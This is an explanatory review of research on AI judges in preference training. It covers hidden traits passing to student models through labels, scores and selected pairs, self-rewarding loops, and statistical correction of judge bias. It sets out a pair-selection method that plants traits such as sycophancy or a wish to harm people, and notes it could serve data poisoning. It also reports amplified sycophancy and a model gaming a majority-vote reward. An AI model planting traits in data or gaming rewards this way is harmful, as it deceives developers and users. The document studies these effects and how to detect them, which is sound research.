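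The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 26,000 lists from a teacher with a cat prompt. A student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, but 87% of the time when training changed only a very small add-on to them.

In lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain how number lists can carry a preference. The system prompt slightly changes the probability of everything the teacher might write, including number lists, so the lists the teacher writes are, on average, a little more probable with the prompt than without it. Each list is very weak evidence of the prompt, but fine-tuning makes thousands of them more probable at once, which can move the student in the same direction as the prompt would.

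The student doesn't need much access to the teacher. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the effect is expected when a student learns from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, but it also occurs when the student sees only the tokens the teacher wrote. A preference label contains far less information, because the judge writes none of the text and only picks the better of two answers.

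### Labels on number lists

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone can pass on a trait, using two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student copy, with no special instructions, wrote five number lists for each prompt. The judge copy calculated the probability of each list twice, once with a neutral system prompt and once with a prompt telling it that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The list whose probability rose most with the animal prompt became the preferred answer, and the list whose probability rose least became the rejected answer. The team then trained the student on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO.

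They also trained two comparison models for each animal. For the control, both of the judge's prompts were neutral, and the judge preferred the list it found most probable. For the other, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. If the labels carry a preference for cats, the student trained on swapped labels should choose cats less often than the control.

The test was 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about the model's favourite animal, each with five options. The first two columns of figures show the change in the average probability of the judge's favourite, apparently in percentage points. The last column shows how often the student trained on the original labels gave that animal a higher probability than the student trained on swapped labels did.

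| Judge's favourite | Original labels, compared with control | Swapped labels, compared with control | Questions where original labels beat swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 82 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 96 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 52 |

The labels had effects in both directions for cats and lions but almost none for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suggest that the judge's original preference for each animal may explain the difference. They also report larger effects for cats and lions than from training on a teacher's own lists, but that compares the full gap between original and swapped labels with a change in one direction. When both methods are measured against the control, labels had the larger effect only for lions. Training on a teacher's lists had effects of 6.5 points for cats, 1.4 for lions and 4.6 for pandas. A second round of training strengthened the effect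 with one training method and weakened it with another.

The results were much less convincing for a more ordinary judge, which saw two lists and picked the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". If transfer had succeeded, the original labels would have beaten the swapped ones on more than 50% of questions. When only a system prompt biased the judge, they did so on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Judges that had acquired the preference through fine-tuning did better for lions and pandas, but still scored only 0–2% for cats.

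Magistrali and colleagues describe the first of these results as robustness to hidden preferences. But losing on every question is a large difference in the wrong direction. Two training runs can produce different models for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite, which may explain this result. The 50 questions are variations on one question, so a small difference between models can change the answer to nearly all of them. Such a difference could also have contributed to the 96% for lions, since the team trained only one model on each version of the labels.

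### Scores in GRPO

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with drift by repeating their runs in pairs. They used GRPO to train two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, to write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, made to favour one animal by either a system prompt or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the logarithm of the probability it gave that list. Unlike Magistrali and colleagues, they didn't subtract a neutral judge's score, so the animal preference accounted for only 0.4–4% of the judge's total effect.

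The two runs in a pair started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but their judges had different favourites, such as elephants and tigers. Kim and Choi measured how much further the first student moved towards elephants, relative to tigers, than the second did. This cancels any change that both judges cause, such as learning the list format.

Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of biasing the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, which made 48 combinations. They excluded two because the student followed the format too rarely, and ran 8 to 28 pairs of runs for each of the others. After correcting for the number of tests, they established transfer in 17 combinations, all in the judge's direction. Six of these used number lists, which can't contain any letters of an animal's name. A stricter correction leaves ten of the 17. In the remaining combinations, the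 effect may be absent or too small to detect.

The effect was small in the cases where it was established. Typically, the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names differed between the students by a factor of about 1.07. If one student were equally likely to answer "elephants" or "tigers", the other would answer "elephants" just under 52% of the time.

### Why some traits transfer and others don't

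Kim and Choi explain these results with a covariance. GRPO makes a list more probable if it scores above the average for its group. The student uses the same weights for lists and for questions about animals, so making a list more probable also affects its answers about animals. Reinforcing one list might slightly raise the probability of "elephant" relative to "tiger", and reinforcing another might lower it.

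The side effects cancel if the elephant judge gives its extra marks equally to both kinds of list, but they add up if it gives them more often to lists that raise "elephant", even though no list has anything to do with elephants. The covariance measures how strongly the difference between the two judges' scores varies with these side effects.

A trait has to pass through four stages to reach the student's answers, and it can fail at any of them:

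| Stage | What has to happen | What Kim and Choi found |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | The judge's favourite changes its scores by more than the normal variation between judges with the same favourite | This happened in 45 of 46 combinations |
| Absorption | The changed scores favour lists that push the student towards that animal | The match was sometimes close to zero or negative |
| Transfer | The pushes add up over 80 training steps while the student changes | The match sometimes appeared, disappeared or reversed during training |
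| Behaviour | The shift reaches the words the student would use in an answer | Sampled choices moved in two of 12 combinations tested, which could be chance |

Absorption best explains why a judge can have a clear favourite without passing it on. In one set of runs, the judges differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning, yet some transferred more than others. The more closely a judge's scores matched the student's side effects before training, the more it tended to transfer (a correlation of 0.65).

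Another experiment supports the idea that the difference between the judges' scores causes the transfer. In two combinations, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and trained both students on the average of the two scores. The students changed as much as before, but the transfer disappeared.

The transferred trait may be closer to a word association than to an attitude. Judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal's name also shifted their preference for large or small numbers. Much of the number preference remained when the prompt said the judge hated the animal. In six combinations chosen for this test, "love" prompts produced transfer in five, "hate" prompts in three and neutral mentions in two.

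The same method also worked for traits that matter more, but less predictably. Kim and Choi prompted judges to favour rudeness, harshness or persuasiveness, and ran 40 pairs for each of 12 combinations. At the end of training, they found transfer in six of the combinations, but in two of those six the student had moved away from the judge's preference. When the students' implied choices between descriptions of their own manner shifted towards the judge's preference, the shift was at most one percentage point.

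### How close this is to ordinary AI feedback

Kim and Choi call the result a risk in "standard GRPO", but their scoring method is unusual for an LLM judge. A typical judge reads an answer and writes a mark or verdict. Their scores came directly from the probability the judge gave the text, which picks up associations that may be too small to change a written mark. Replacing the scores in each group with their ranks didn't noticeably alter the transfer, so the exact scores aren't essential. But a judge that marks out of ten would give many of the eight lists the same mark, losing much of the ranking. Magistrali and colleagues' trial with ordinary verdicts is the closest available test, and its results were often in the opposite direction to the one expected.

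Most of the evidence also depends on the judge and student starting as the same model. When Kim and Choi used a judge from the other model family, the judge's favourite still affected its scores, but they did not establish transfer in any combination. The same was true in 16 tests with larger, 8B judges, half of them from the student's own family. On the same lists, the new judges' preferences had a correlation of at most 0.12 with those of the student's own model. These tests could have missed a weak effect, because they used eight pairs of runs per combination and every established result had needed at least 16. But when Kim and Choi pooled all the combinations, judges that started as the same model as the student had a clearly larger effect than the others.

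Developers sometimes use closely related judges and policies. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained a Qwen3 4B policy with a judge built on a model of the same family and size. If the judge is the policy itself, as in DeepSeek-V4, it has no separate trait to pass on, but its scores could still reinforce a trait the policy already has. The policy is most at risk of acquiring a new trait when a developer fine-tunes the judge from the policy's starting model and unintentionally gives the judge a preference.

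### Selecting pairs that carry a trait

A trait can also enter training through the choice of pairs, even if every label stays the same. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an existing preference dataset and a system prompt s that describes the trait. For each prompt x, with preferred answer A and rejected answer B, a model π gives the pair a score:

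w = [log π(A|x, s) − log π(B|x, s)] − [log π(A|x) − log π(B|x)]

The score measures how much the system prompt strengthens the model's preference for A over B. If the model finds A twice as probable as B without the system prompt and three times as probable with it, the score w is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The method, logit-linear selection, keeps the pairs with the highest scores. Magistrali and colleagues' judge did almost the same thing on a smaller scale. Out of five lists, it chose the two that gained most and least from the animal prompt, and those two form the highest-scoring pair.

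One of the researchers describes an experiment in a talk, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026). OLMo 2 7B scored the examples in Tulu 2.5, a standard dataset for training helpful assistants, and the team kept the top-scoring tenth. They removed examples directly related to the trait, including any that mentioned a target animal. They used only English examples to teach a model to reply in another language. After training, one model's answer to a question about personal budgets included a warning about "the elephant in the bushes".

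*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the selected pairs affected models with different architectures. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the selection with OLMo 2 1B and traits closer to real safety concerns. They chose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to convey either sycophancy or a wish to harm people, cut each answer to its first 20 tokens, and trained five models with DPO. All five showed more of the intended trait than they did before training or after training on randomly chosen pairs.

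Human labels don't prevent hidden traits from passing to a model. Feng and colleagues transferred a preference for owls using pairs from SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers whose labels come from readers' votes. The transfer was stronger when they raised DPO's penalty β from 0.04 to 0.16, and almost disappeared when they lowered it to 0.02.

This result is the opposite of the earlier calculation, in which a weaker penalty magnifies the judge's bias. That calculation applies to features of the answers that the labels reward, such as bullets, but these pairs were not about owls. Feng and colleagues suggest that a stronger penalty favours simple changes to the student, such as a general preference for owls. A developer who raises β to limit a visible bias might therefore strengthen a hidden one, though the experiment covered only one small model and one harmless preference.

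All three teams deliberately selected pairs for a trait. Developers already use models to select pairs, as in ActiveUltraFeedback, but for quality or informativeness. For a hidden trait to be passed on by accident, a filter would have to favour the same pairs that selecting for the trait would. Deliberate data poisoning is easier to imagine, since an attacker could publish a selection of real pairs without changing their text or labels.

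### Why selected pairs work across models

The selected pairs affected several model families, which seems to conflict with Kim and Choi's finding that their judges' scores did not. The most likely explanation is that the pairs contained ordinary language. Two models are unlikely to both associate elephants with the number 7.31. But an answer can be slightly more agreeable than its rival without mentioning sycophancy, and models from different families will probably represent that difference in similar ways. Syla and Li also expect transfer between models that represent prompts and answers similarly.

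Kim and Choi's data partly support this explanation. When the judges came from the other family, little carried over, and what did came from the letters in the animals' names. Every judge favoured those letters, and the number lists had no such shared cue.

Feng and colleagues describe a similar dispute about phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answers ordinary instructions, a filter removes every reference to the preference, and the preference can still pass between models. Follow-up work found that people and LLM judges could often identify subtle traces of the preference in the filtered answers, so the answers may have been more related to it than they seemed. But meaning in the data may not fully explain how traits pass between models, because Feng and colleagues also found weak subliminal learning between different base models.

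Using a judge from another model family should therefore help against accidental associations of the kind Kim and Choi studied, but less against a trait that shows faintly in the meaning of many answers.

### Finding a trait before training

Reading individual pairs is a poor way to find a trait that is spread thinly across thousands of them. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, looks for a system prompt that explains the whole dataset. It has three steps:

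1. Keep the model's weights fixed and train a "soft prompt", a set of adjustable numbers in the place of a system prompt, to fit the data as well as possible.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. Build the reply one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best fit a sample of the training data.

SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number lists written by teacher models with a favourite animal, and 18 of them named the right animal. An earlier method that also asks the model to put a soft prompt into words got seven right, and seven other methods got none. SALVE often found the animal even when ordinary training on the lists barely changed the student model. So a dataset can contain a hidden trait that doesn't affect the first model trained on it but might appear later under different training settings.

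Hu and colleagues adapted SALVE to the DPO loss and ran it on the selected preference pairs three times for each model and trait. An LLM auditor read each recovered prompt and predicted five changes in behaviour, and another LLM checked whether any matched the trait. For almost every model, at least one run gave a prompt that clearly revealed the trait, while prompts from randomly chosen pairs almost never did.

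Single runs of SALVE were unreliable. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data included "I will only compliment you", which reveals the trait, but another included an offer to give the user "the best movie", which wouldn't help an auditor identify it. SALVE was also less reliable on number lists when the researchers had given the teacher its preference by altering its internal activations instead of using a system prompt. A trait that a judge acquired through fine-tuning may therefore be harder to put into words. Hu and colleagues didn't test labels from a biased judge.

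GRPO has no fixed set of pairs to examine before training. Kim and Choi suggest checking the judge instead, by prompting it with a trait and its opposite and comparing its scores on the student's outputs. In their tests of rudeness, harshness and persuasiveness, the check predicted which three combinations would show no transfer and which way the other nine would first move. It didn't predict that two would later reverse, and it can find only traits that the developer thinks to test.

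## Does a model that judges itself drift further each round?

Most judges in the experiments so far stay fixed while the policy learns. When a model judges its own answers, each round of training changes the judge too, so a bias could grow in both its judgments and its answers. Experiments have found that some biases grow this way, while others level off or fade. The outcome depends largely on whether the training rewards a trait or only copies it.

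### How self-rewarding training works

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used Llama 2 70B as both policy and judge. They started with human data, fine-tuning the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model had written those example scores, but the team kept only the ones whose order matched human rankings. Each later round had four steps:

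1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of five, three times, and the software averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, and DPO on these pairs produces the next model.

The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column shows how often the model, acting as judge, ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

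| Training so far | Win rate (%) | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 9.9 | 1,092 | 78.7 |
| One self-rewarding round | 15.4 | 1,552 | 80.4 |
| Two self-rewarding rounds | 20.4 | 2,552 | 81.7 |

The win rate and the length of the answers both more than doubled, so GPT-4 may have been rewarding length. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that win rates corrected for length show no such improvement. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the later models by a growing margin. This is some evidence of real improvement, but the test was small and the researchers were the raters. Over the two rounds, scores fell slightly on two tests of factual knowledge, from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge,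 a set of science questions, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions.

The judge didn't get worse, at least on this test, but the two self-rewarding rounds added only three points of agreement, compared with almost 14 from the human-checked scoring examples. The test also used answers written by people, so it couldn't show whether the judge was overrating the model's own increasingly long answers.

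Yuan and colleagues stopped there and expected the gains to level off eventually. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports three rounds of a similar method. For a Llama 3 8B model, the length-corrected win rate was 20.3% after the first round, 21.8% after the second and 16.9% after the third. The researchers used the same prompts in every round and suspect this contributed to the fall.

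### Judging the judgements

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a Llama 3 8B model writes answers, judges them, and then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its own judgements of the same answer and picking the more accurate one. The researchers used DPO to train the model on the preferred answers and judgements in the first two of four rounds, and on the preferred answers alone in the last two.

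They also added a rule to control length. The preferred answer was the shortest of those with scores close to the top, and the rejected answer was the longest of those with scores close to the bottom. The table compares length-corrected win rates for the full method and for self-rewarding training with the same kind of rule.

| Round | Self-rewarding (%) | Meta-rewarding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 25.5 | 25.5 |
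| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters with both methods, so a developer who knows about a bias can sometimes stop it growing with a simple rule. The gains also can't be due to length alone. However, all the comparisons were judged by GPT-4 rather than by people.

The judge did drift in another way, towards higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time before training and 98% of the time after one round. Training on those choices raised the judge's average score for answers from the original model from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five in two rounds.

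If every score had risen equally, the preference pairs would have stayed the same. But scores can't go above five, and in the experiments, crowding near the top made it harder for the judge to tell good answers apart. The judge's agreement with human rankings improved at first, but this didn't last through the later rounds.

### Evidence that bias grows

A model can also increasingly overrate its own answers without any training. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied self-refinement, in which a model criticises its own answer, rewrites it and keeps the new version only if it gives that version a higher score. They defined self-bias as the model's score for its own answer minus the score the answer deserves.

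In the main test, models translated sentences from four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, into English. Scores ranged from −25 to 0 (a perfect translation). A graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before and after ten rounds of refinement. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations had not measurably improved, although they scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency.

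Part of this growth probably comes from keeping only higher-scoring versions, which tends to select answers the judge has overrated. This happens even when the judge has no bias, because its scores still contain random errors. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of five points and the translations are equally good. The top-scoring translation will be overrated by about 5 points on average with four candidates and about 10 with 32. When Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B choose its own best translation, its self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. Selection could therefore explain most of the increase.

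Such random errors only add noise to the labels, but Xu and colleagues also found a systematic error. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated translations from another system, then scored them more generously after rewriting them in their own words, even though the rewriting made them worse. A self-rewarding loop would reward such an error in every round.

Magistrali and colleagues tested whether hidden traits grow with further training. In the first round, a judge with a favourite animal labelled a student's number lists, and students trained on the labels. The trained students then wrote new lists, the same judge labelled them, and the students trained again. The table shows the difference in preference for the judge's favourite between students trained on original labels and those trained on swapped labels, apparently in percentage points.

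| Judge's favourite | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Fine-tuning, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 1.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | 2.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Magistrali and colleagues report in their abstract that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds, but they did so only when the students imitated the preferred lists. With DPO, the effect shrank for all three animals, though for cats and lions it remained larger than with imitation. The experiment had only two rounds and one model for each version of the labels, so some of these changes could be due to chance. The judge also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tests repeated labelling rather than self-judgement.

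### Evidence that traits settle

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, followed traits over many more rounds. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave each model one of seven traits: mystical bliss, a superstitious belief in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, misalignment (risky financial advice) or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one.

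GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 100 how strongly each model showed its trait, using 12 test prompts per trait. For the imitation runs, the team counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's, so slower growth wouldn't count.

| Training | Starting point of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Original model | Traits mostly held steady or faded |
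| Imitating documents | Original model | Traits grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Imitating documents | Previous model | No clear growth |
| DPO | Previous model | Traits usually grew |
| DPO | Original model | Traits mostly held steady |

In the longest imitation runs, which lasted 20 rounds, bliss held steady. When a trait did grow, the growth was hard to reproduce. The team repeated those runs, changing only the random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of the 170 repeats that reused the first trained model, but in only one of the 170 that retrained that model too.

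The second figure may understate how often growth occurs. For hopelessness, two extra training examples could determine whether a model barely had the trait or showed it clearly, so many of the retrained models probably lacked it at the start. When the first model stayed the same, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 runs.

Roe and colleagues regard lost coherence as a natural limit on growth, because many amplified models ended up repeating apologies or emojis. Sycophancy was an exception, as some models kept praising users' plans in fluent sentences, including plans to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils. People might not notice such a model breaking down, and some would like its answers.

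The DPO experiments covered four traits and one model, Qwen3 4B. Bliss and belief in luck grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely changed. Once a model had the trait, the team labelled the latest version's answers as preferred and an earlier version's as rejected, without a judge comparing them, to imitate users who like each new version better. The rejected answers usually came from the original model, but belief in luck also grew when they came from the version just before the latest. The results therefore show what happens if preferences keep favouring the newest model, but not whether an LLM judge would favour it.

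### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. In their version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it:

r(x, y) = log π(y|x)

They measure a poor start by κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the original model's favourite answer. If the favourite always has a probability of 10%, κ₀ is 10. After T rounds with n training examples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

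(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability that a favourite answer ever has, and γ is the smallest log-probability gap between a favourite and the next most likely answer. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with more rounds, so the starting model's low confidence in its answers eventually stops hurting the results.

The model is guaranteed to become confident in its own most probable answer. Neither the reward nor the bound includes human preference, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are not aimed at fitting an external preference. Substituting their reward into the exact solution given earlier gives a new policy proportional to π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β). This makes probable answers more probable without changing their order, so if the top answer is wrong, it remains on top.

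This also undermines their suggestion that the process protects a flawed model from amplifying its own biases, because the process amplifies a bias towards a particular answer. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarises a related result by Ren and colleagues, in which repeated self-training steadily strengthens a model's initial biases if the model learns as a Bayesian would.

Some experiments use majority voting to reward a model's confidence. The model answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as the self-assigned reward jumped. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that worked out the right answers to science problems but then gave "0" as its final answer. All its attempts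 agreed, so it earned the full reward.

Greater confidence can still improve a model whose most probable answers are usually right. If it gives the correct answer 60% of the time and training raises this to nearly 100%, users benefit. But training makes the model worse on questions where the correct answer is its second most probable. The judge used by Yuan and colleagues could in principle do better, because it scores each answer against written criteria and can therefore mark down a mistake in a probable answer. The theorem does not cover their method for the same reason.

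### Why the results differ

By the same formula, the result depends on which parts of the loop change between rounds. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and initially picks one of them 60% of the time. The table shows how often it picks that answer after further rounds with β = 2, if training reaches the exact solution each time. An updated judge rewards answers according to their probability under the latest model, while a fixed judge uses their probability under the original model.

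| Judge | Reference policy | After 1 round (%) | After 4 rounds (%) | After 10 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | Updated | 65 | 89 | Over 99.9 |
| Fixed | Updated | 65 | 77 | 92 |
| Updated | Original | 65 | 69 | 69 |
| Fixed | Original | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Returning to the original reference stops the growth here only because the penalty is strong. If the judge is updated and β is 1 or below, the preference would keep growing anyway. Developers often set β near 0.1, although real training usually stops well short of the exact solution.

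In Roe and colleagues' experiments, each round of DPO started from its reference policy, so returning to the original model reset both the starting point and the reference. But starting from the previous model did not make traits grow when the models imitated documents, so the starting point can't fully explain the growth. Imitation does not reward a model for showing more of a trait than its examples do. DPO rewards the difference between two answers, so each round strengthens the trait as long as the newest model shows more of it than the model it is compared with.

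Copying isn't always safe, though. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek and Di Gennaro (2026) repeatedly trained a safe model on its own safe answers while giving it an additional harmless cue, and the model became more misaligned over the rounds. The cue may have acted like a reward by pushing every round in the same direction.

Outside data can also keep a loop stable. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that, in a simplified loop, an output with an early advantage eventually takes over if models train only on selected model outputs. With enough reference data from outside the loop, the system reaches the same balance wherever it starts. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a gender gap in predicting people's occupations generally grew over rounds of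 training on synthetic text, but stayed roughly level when models trained on human-written text.

A policy can drift even when its judge is fixed, because it can keep exploiting the same error. Using a fixed reward model, Zhang and colleagues found that one round of iterative DPO on 20,000 pairs produced about as much formatting bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and that later rounds added more. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that with a separate reward model and no length penalty, answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round.

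Updating the judge can improve it. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge trained alongside the policy improved from 92.6% to 94.0% on RM-Bench, a standard test of reward models. *RecurSE* (2026) trains a judge with a checker that examines its reasoning. Progress stopped early when the checker was frozen but continued when it was updated along with the judge. Rewarding the judge for agreeing with itself led to collapse. The training signal therefore seems to matter more than whether the judge is updated.

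## Can a small set of human labels correct the judge?

Few developers can pay people to label every pair, but many can afford a few hundred labels. If people and the judge both label the same random sample, the average difference between their labels estimates the judge's average error. The developer can then subtract that error from the result on a much larger set that only the judge has labelled, without knowing whether the judge favours long answers, lists or its own style. This method works for measuring a finished model, though it saves fewer human labels than one might expect. Training is harder to correct because the policy's answers change during training.

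### Correcting a win rate

Suppose a judge compares a new model with an older one on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new model's answer on 62% of them. On 500 other prompts from the same source, people and the judge both compare the answers. The judge prefers the new model on 61% of these and people prefer it on 54%, so the judge is about seven points too generous. The corrected win rate is

62 + (54 − 61) = 55%

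Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The result is right on average however bad the judge is, but its precision depends on the 500 human labels. Suppose people and the judge disagree on 125 of those prompts. The judge favours the new model on 80 of them, and people favour it on the other 45. The corrected figure then has a standard error of 2.3 points, slightly larger than the 2.2 points from the human labels alone, because the uncertainty in the seven-point gap cancels the benefit of 10,000 extra verdicts.

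*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a better version, which takes a weighted average of the corrected figure and the one from human labels alone. In this example, the best weight for the corrected figure is 0.48.

| Estimate | Win rate (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 prompts | 62 | 0.5, ignoring bias |
| People alone, 500 prompts | 54 | 2.2 |
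| Judge with full correction | 55 | 2.3 |
| Weighted average | 54.5 | 2.0 |

The weighted average is as precise as about 650 human labels, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add as much precision as about 150 more human labels would. If the judge agreed with people on 90% of the prompts instead of 75%, with the same win rates, its verdicts would add as much as about 800.

Corrected estimates can still be imprecise. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini overestimated a win rate in comparisons involving Claude 4 Opus. Corrections using true labels for a random 10% of the data gave 90% intervals that contained the true value about 90% of the time, but the intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average.

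An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, gave intervals roughly three times as wide. It works backwards from the judge's error rates, which magnifies any sampling error. If the judge is right 65% of the time whichever answer is better, the error is multiplied by 1/(0.65 + 0.65 − 1), or about 3.3. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the number of human labels this correction needs before it reliably reduces bias grows with 2q/(2q − 1)², where q is the judge's accuracy. By that formula, a judge that is right 60% of the time needs about eleven times as many labels as one that is right 90% of the time.

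Comparing several models takes even more labels. A judge may overrate one model by seven points and another by two, and applying the same correction to both would leave a five-point error in the comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for one model.

### How many human labels a judge can save

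Dorner and colleagues showed that, even with unlimited verdicts, a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Their main result is that this factor cannot exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating.

An exam with right and wrong answers shows why. Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions correctly and the judge grades 95% of those answers correctly, so the two make equally many mistakes. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer and errs only by marking right answers wrong. Even then, half of the answers it marks wrong are right. ρ² is then 0.47, and each human label combined with the judge's labels is as informative as 1.9 human labels alone.

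The limit does not apply when a strong judge evaluates a weaker model, as GPT-4 did in AlpacaFarm. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. A company testing a model that is better than any available judge can therefore expect to need at least half as many human labels as it would without a judge.

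For preference comparisons, the agreement rate gives a rough estimate of ρ. If two models are evenly matched and the judge's errors favour neither, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus 1.

| Judge's agreement with people (%) | Human labels that one label can replace, at most |
|---|---|
| 65 | 1.1 |
| 75 | 1.3 |
| 85 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 2.8 |
| 95 | 5.3 |

At the 65% agreement of AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, unlimited verdicts would make 1,000 human labels about as informative as 1,100.

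High agreement doesn't rule out bias either. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with 85% agreement can still overestimate or underestimate a given model's score by up to 15 points. In the worst case, it could rank two models wrongly even if their true scores were almost 30 points apart. They also used GPT-4, which answers 84% of MMLU questions correctly, to rank Claude Sonnet against hypothetical versions of it with some mistakes fixed. GPT-4's labels put them badly out of order. When a judge is mistaken about a question, it marks a model down for answering correctly, so it can penalise the improvements a developer wants to measure.

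### Correcting the training loss

Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to DPO. Their method, debiased DPO, works as follows:

1. Calculate the usual DPO loss on the large set, using the judge's labels.
2. On the small set, calculate the loss once with the judge's labels and once with the human labels.
3. Subtract the difference between those two losses from the loss on the large set.
4. Train the policy to minimise the result.

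In the earlier example of equally good bulleted and plain answers, people choose each half the time and the judge chooses the bulleted one 60% of the time. The judge's extra ten points appear in both the small and large sets, so the subtraction removes them, and on average the policy trains as if the labels were split evenly. If the answers in the small set came from a different model, the method gives more weight to the pairs that the large set's model would have been more likely to generate.

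Pairs on which people and the judge agree contribute nothing to the correction. For each pair on which they disagree, the correction pushes the policy towards the human choice, and this push doesn't weaken as the policy learns. A large policy could therefore keep lowering its loss by memorising a few disputed pairs. The theory assumes bounded rewards and a policy of limited complexity, which rules this out, but a developer would have to watch for it in practice.

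Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the trained policy's reward can fall short of the best achievable reward. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of AI labels grows. Another shrinks as the number of human labels grows or as the judge disagrees with people less often. A third comes from errors in the weights and disappears if the weights are exact. All three grow as the divergence penalty β gets smaller.

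The bound is too loose to show how much a judge reduces the need for human labels. In the part of the bound that depends on those labels, a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs has the same effect as ten times as many human labels, which is well above Dorner and colleagues' limit. But by the same formula, a judge that chose at random would double the value of the human labels, even though its choices carry no information about what people prefer.

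The experiments started with a complete set of "true" labels. In three of the tests below, the team flipped 40% of them at random to imitate a bad judge, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. In the fourth, a small Qwen model supplied the bad labels and a larger one supplied the true labels. Win rates are against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks. The last column shows how much of the gap between mixed and true labels the correction closed.

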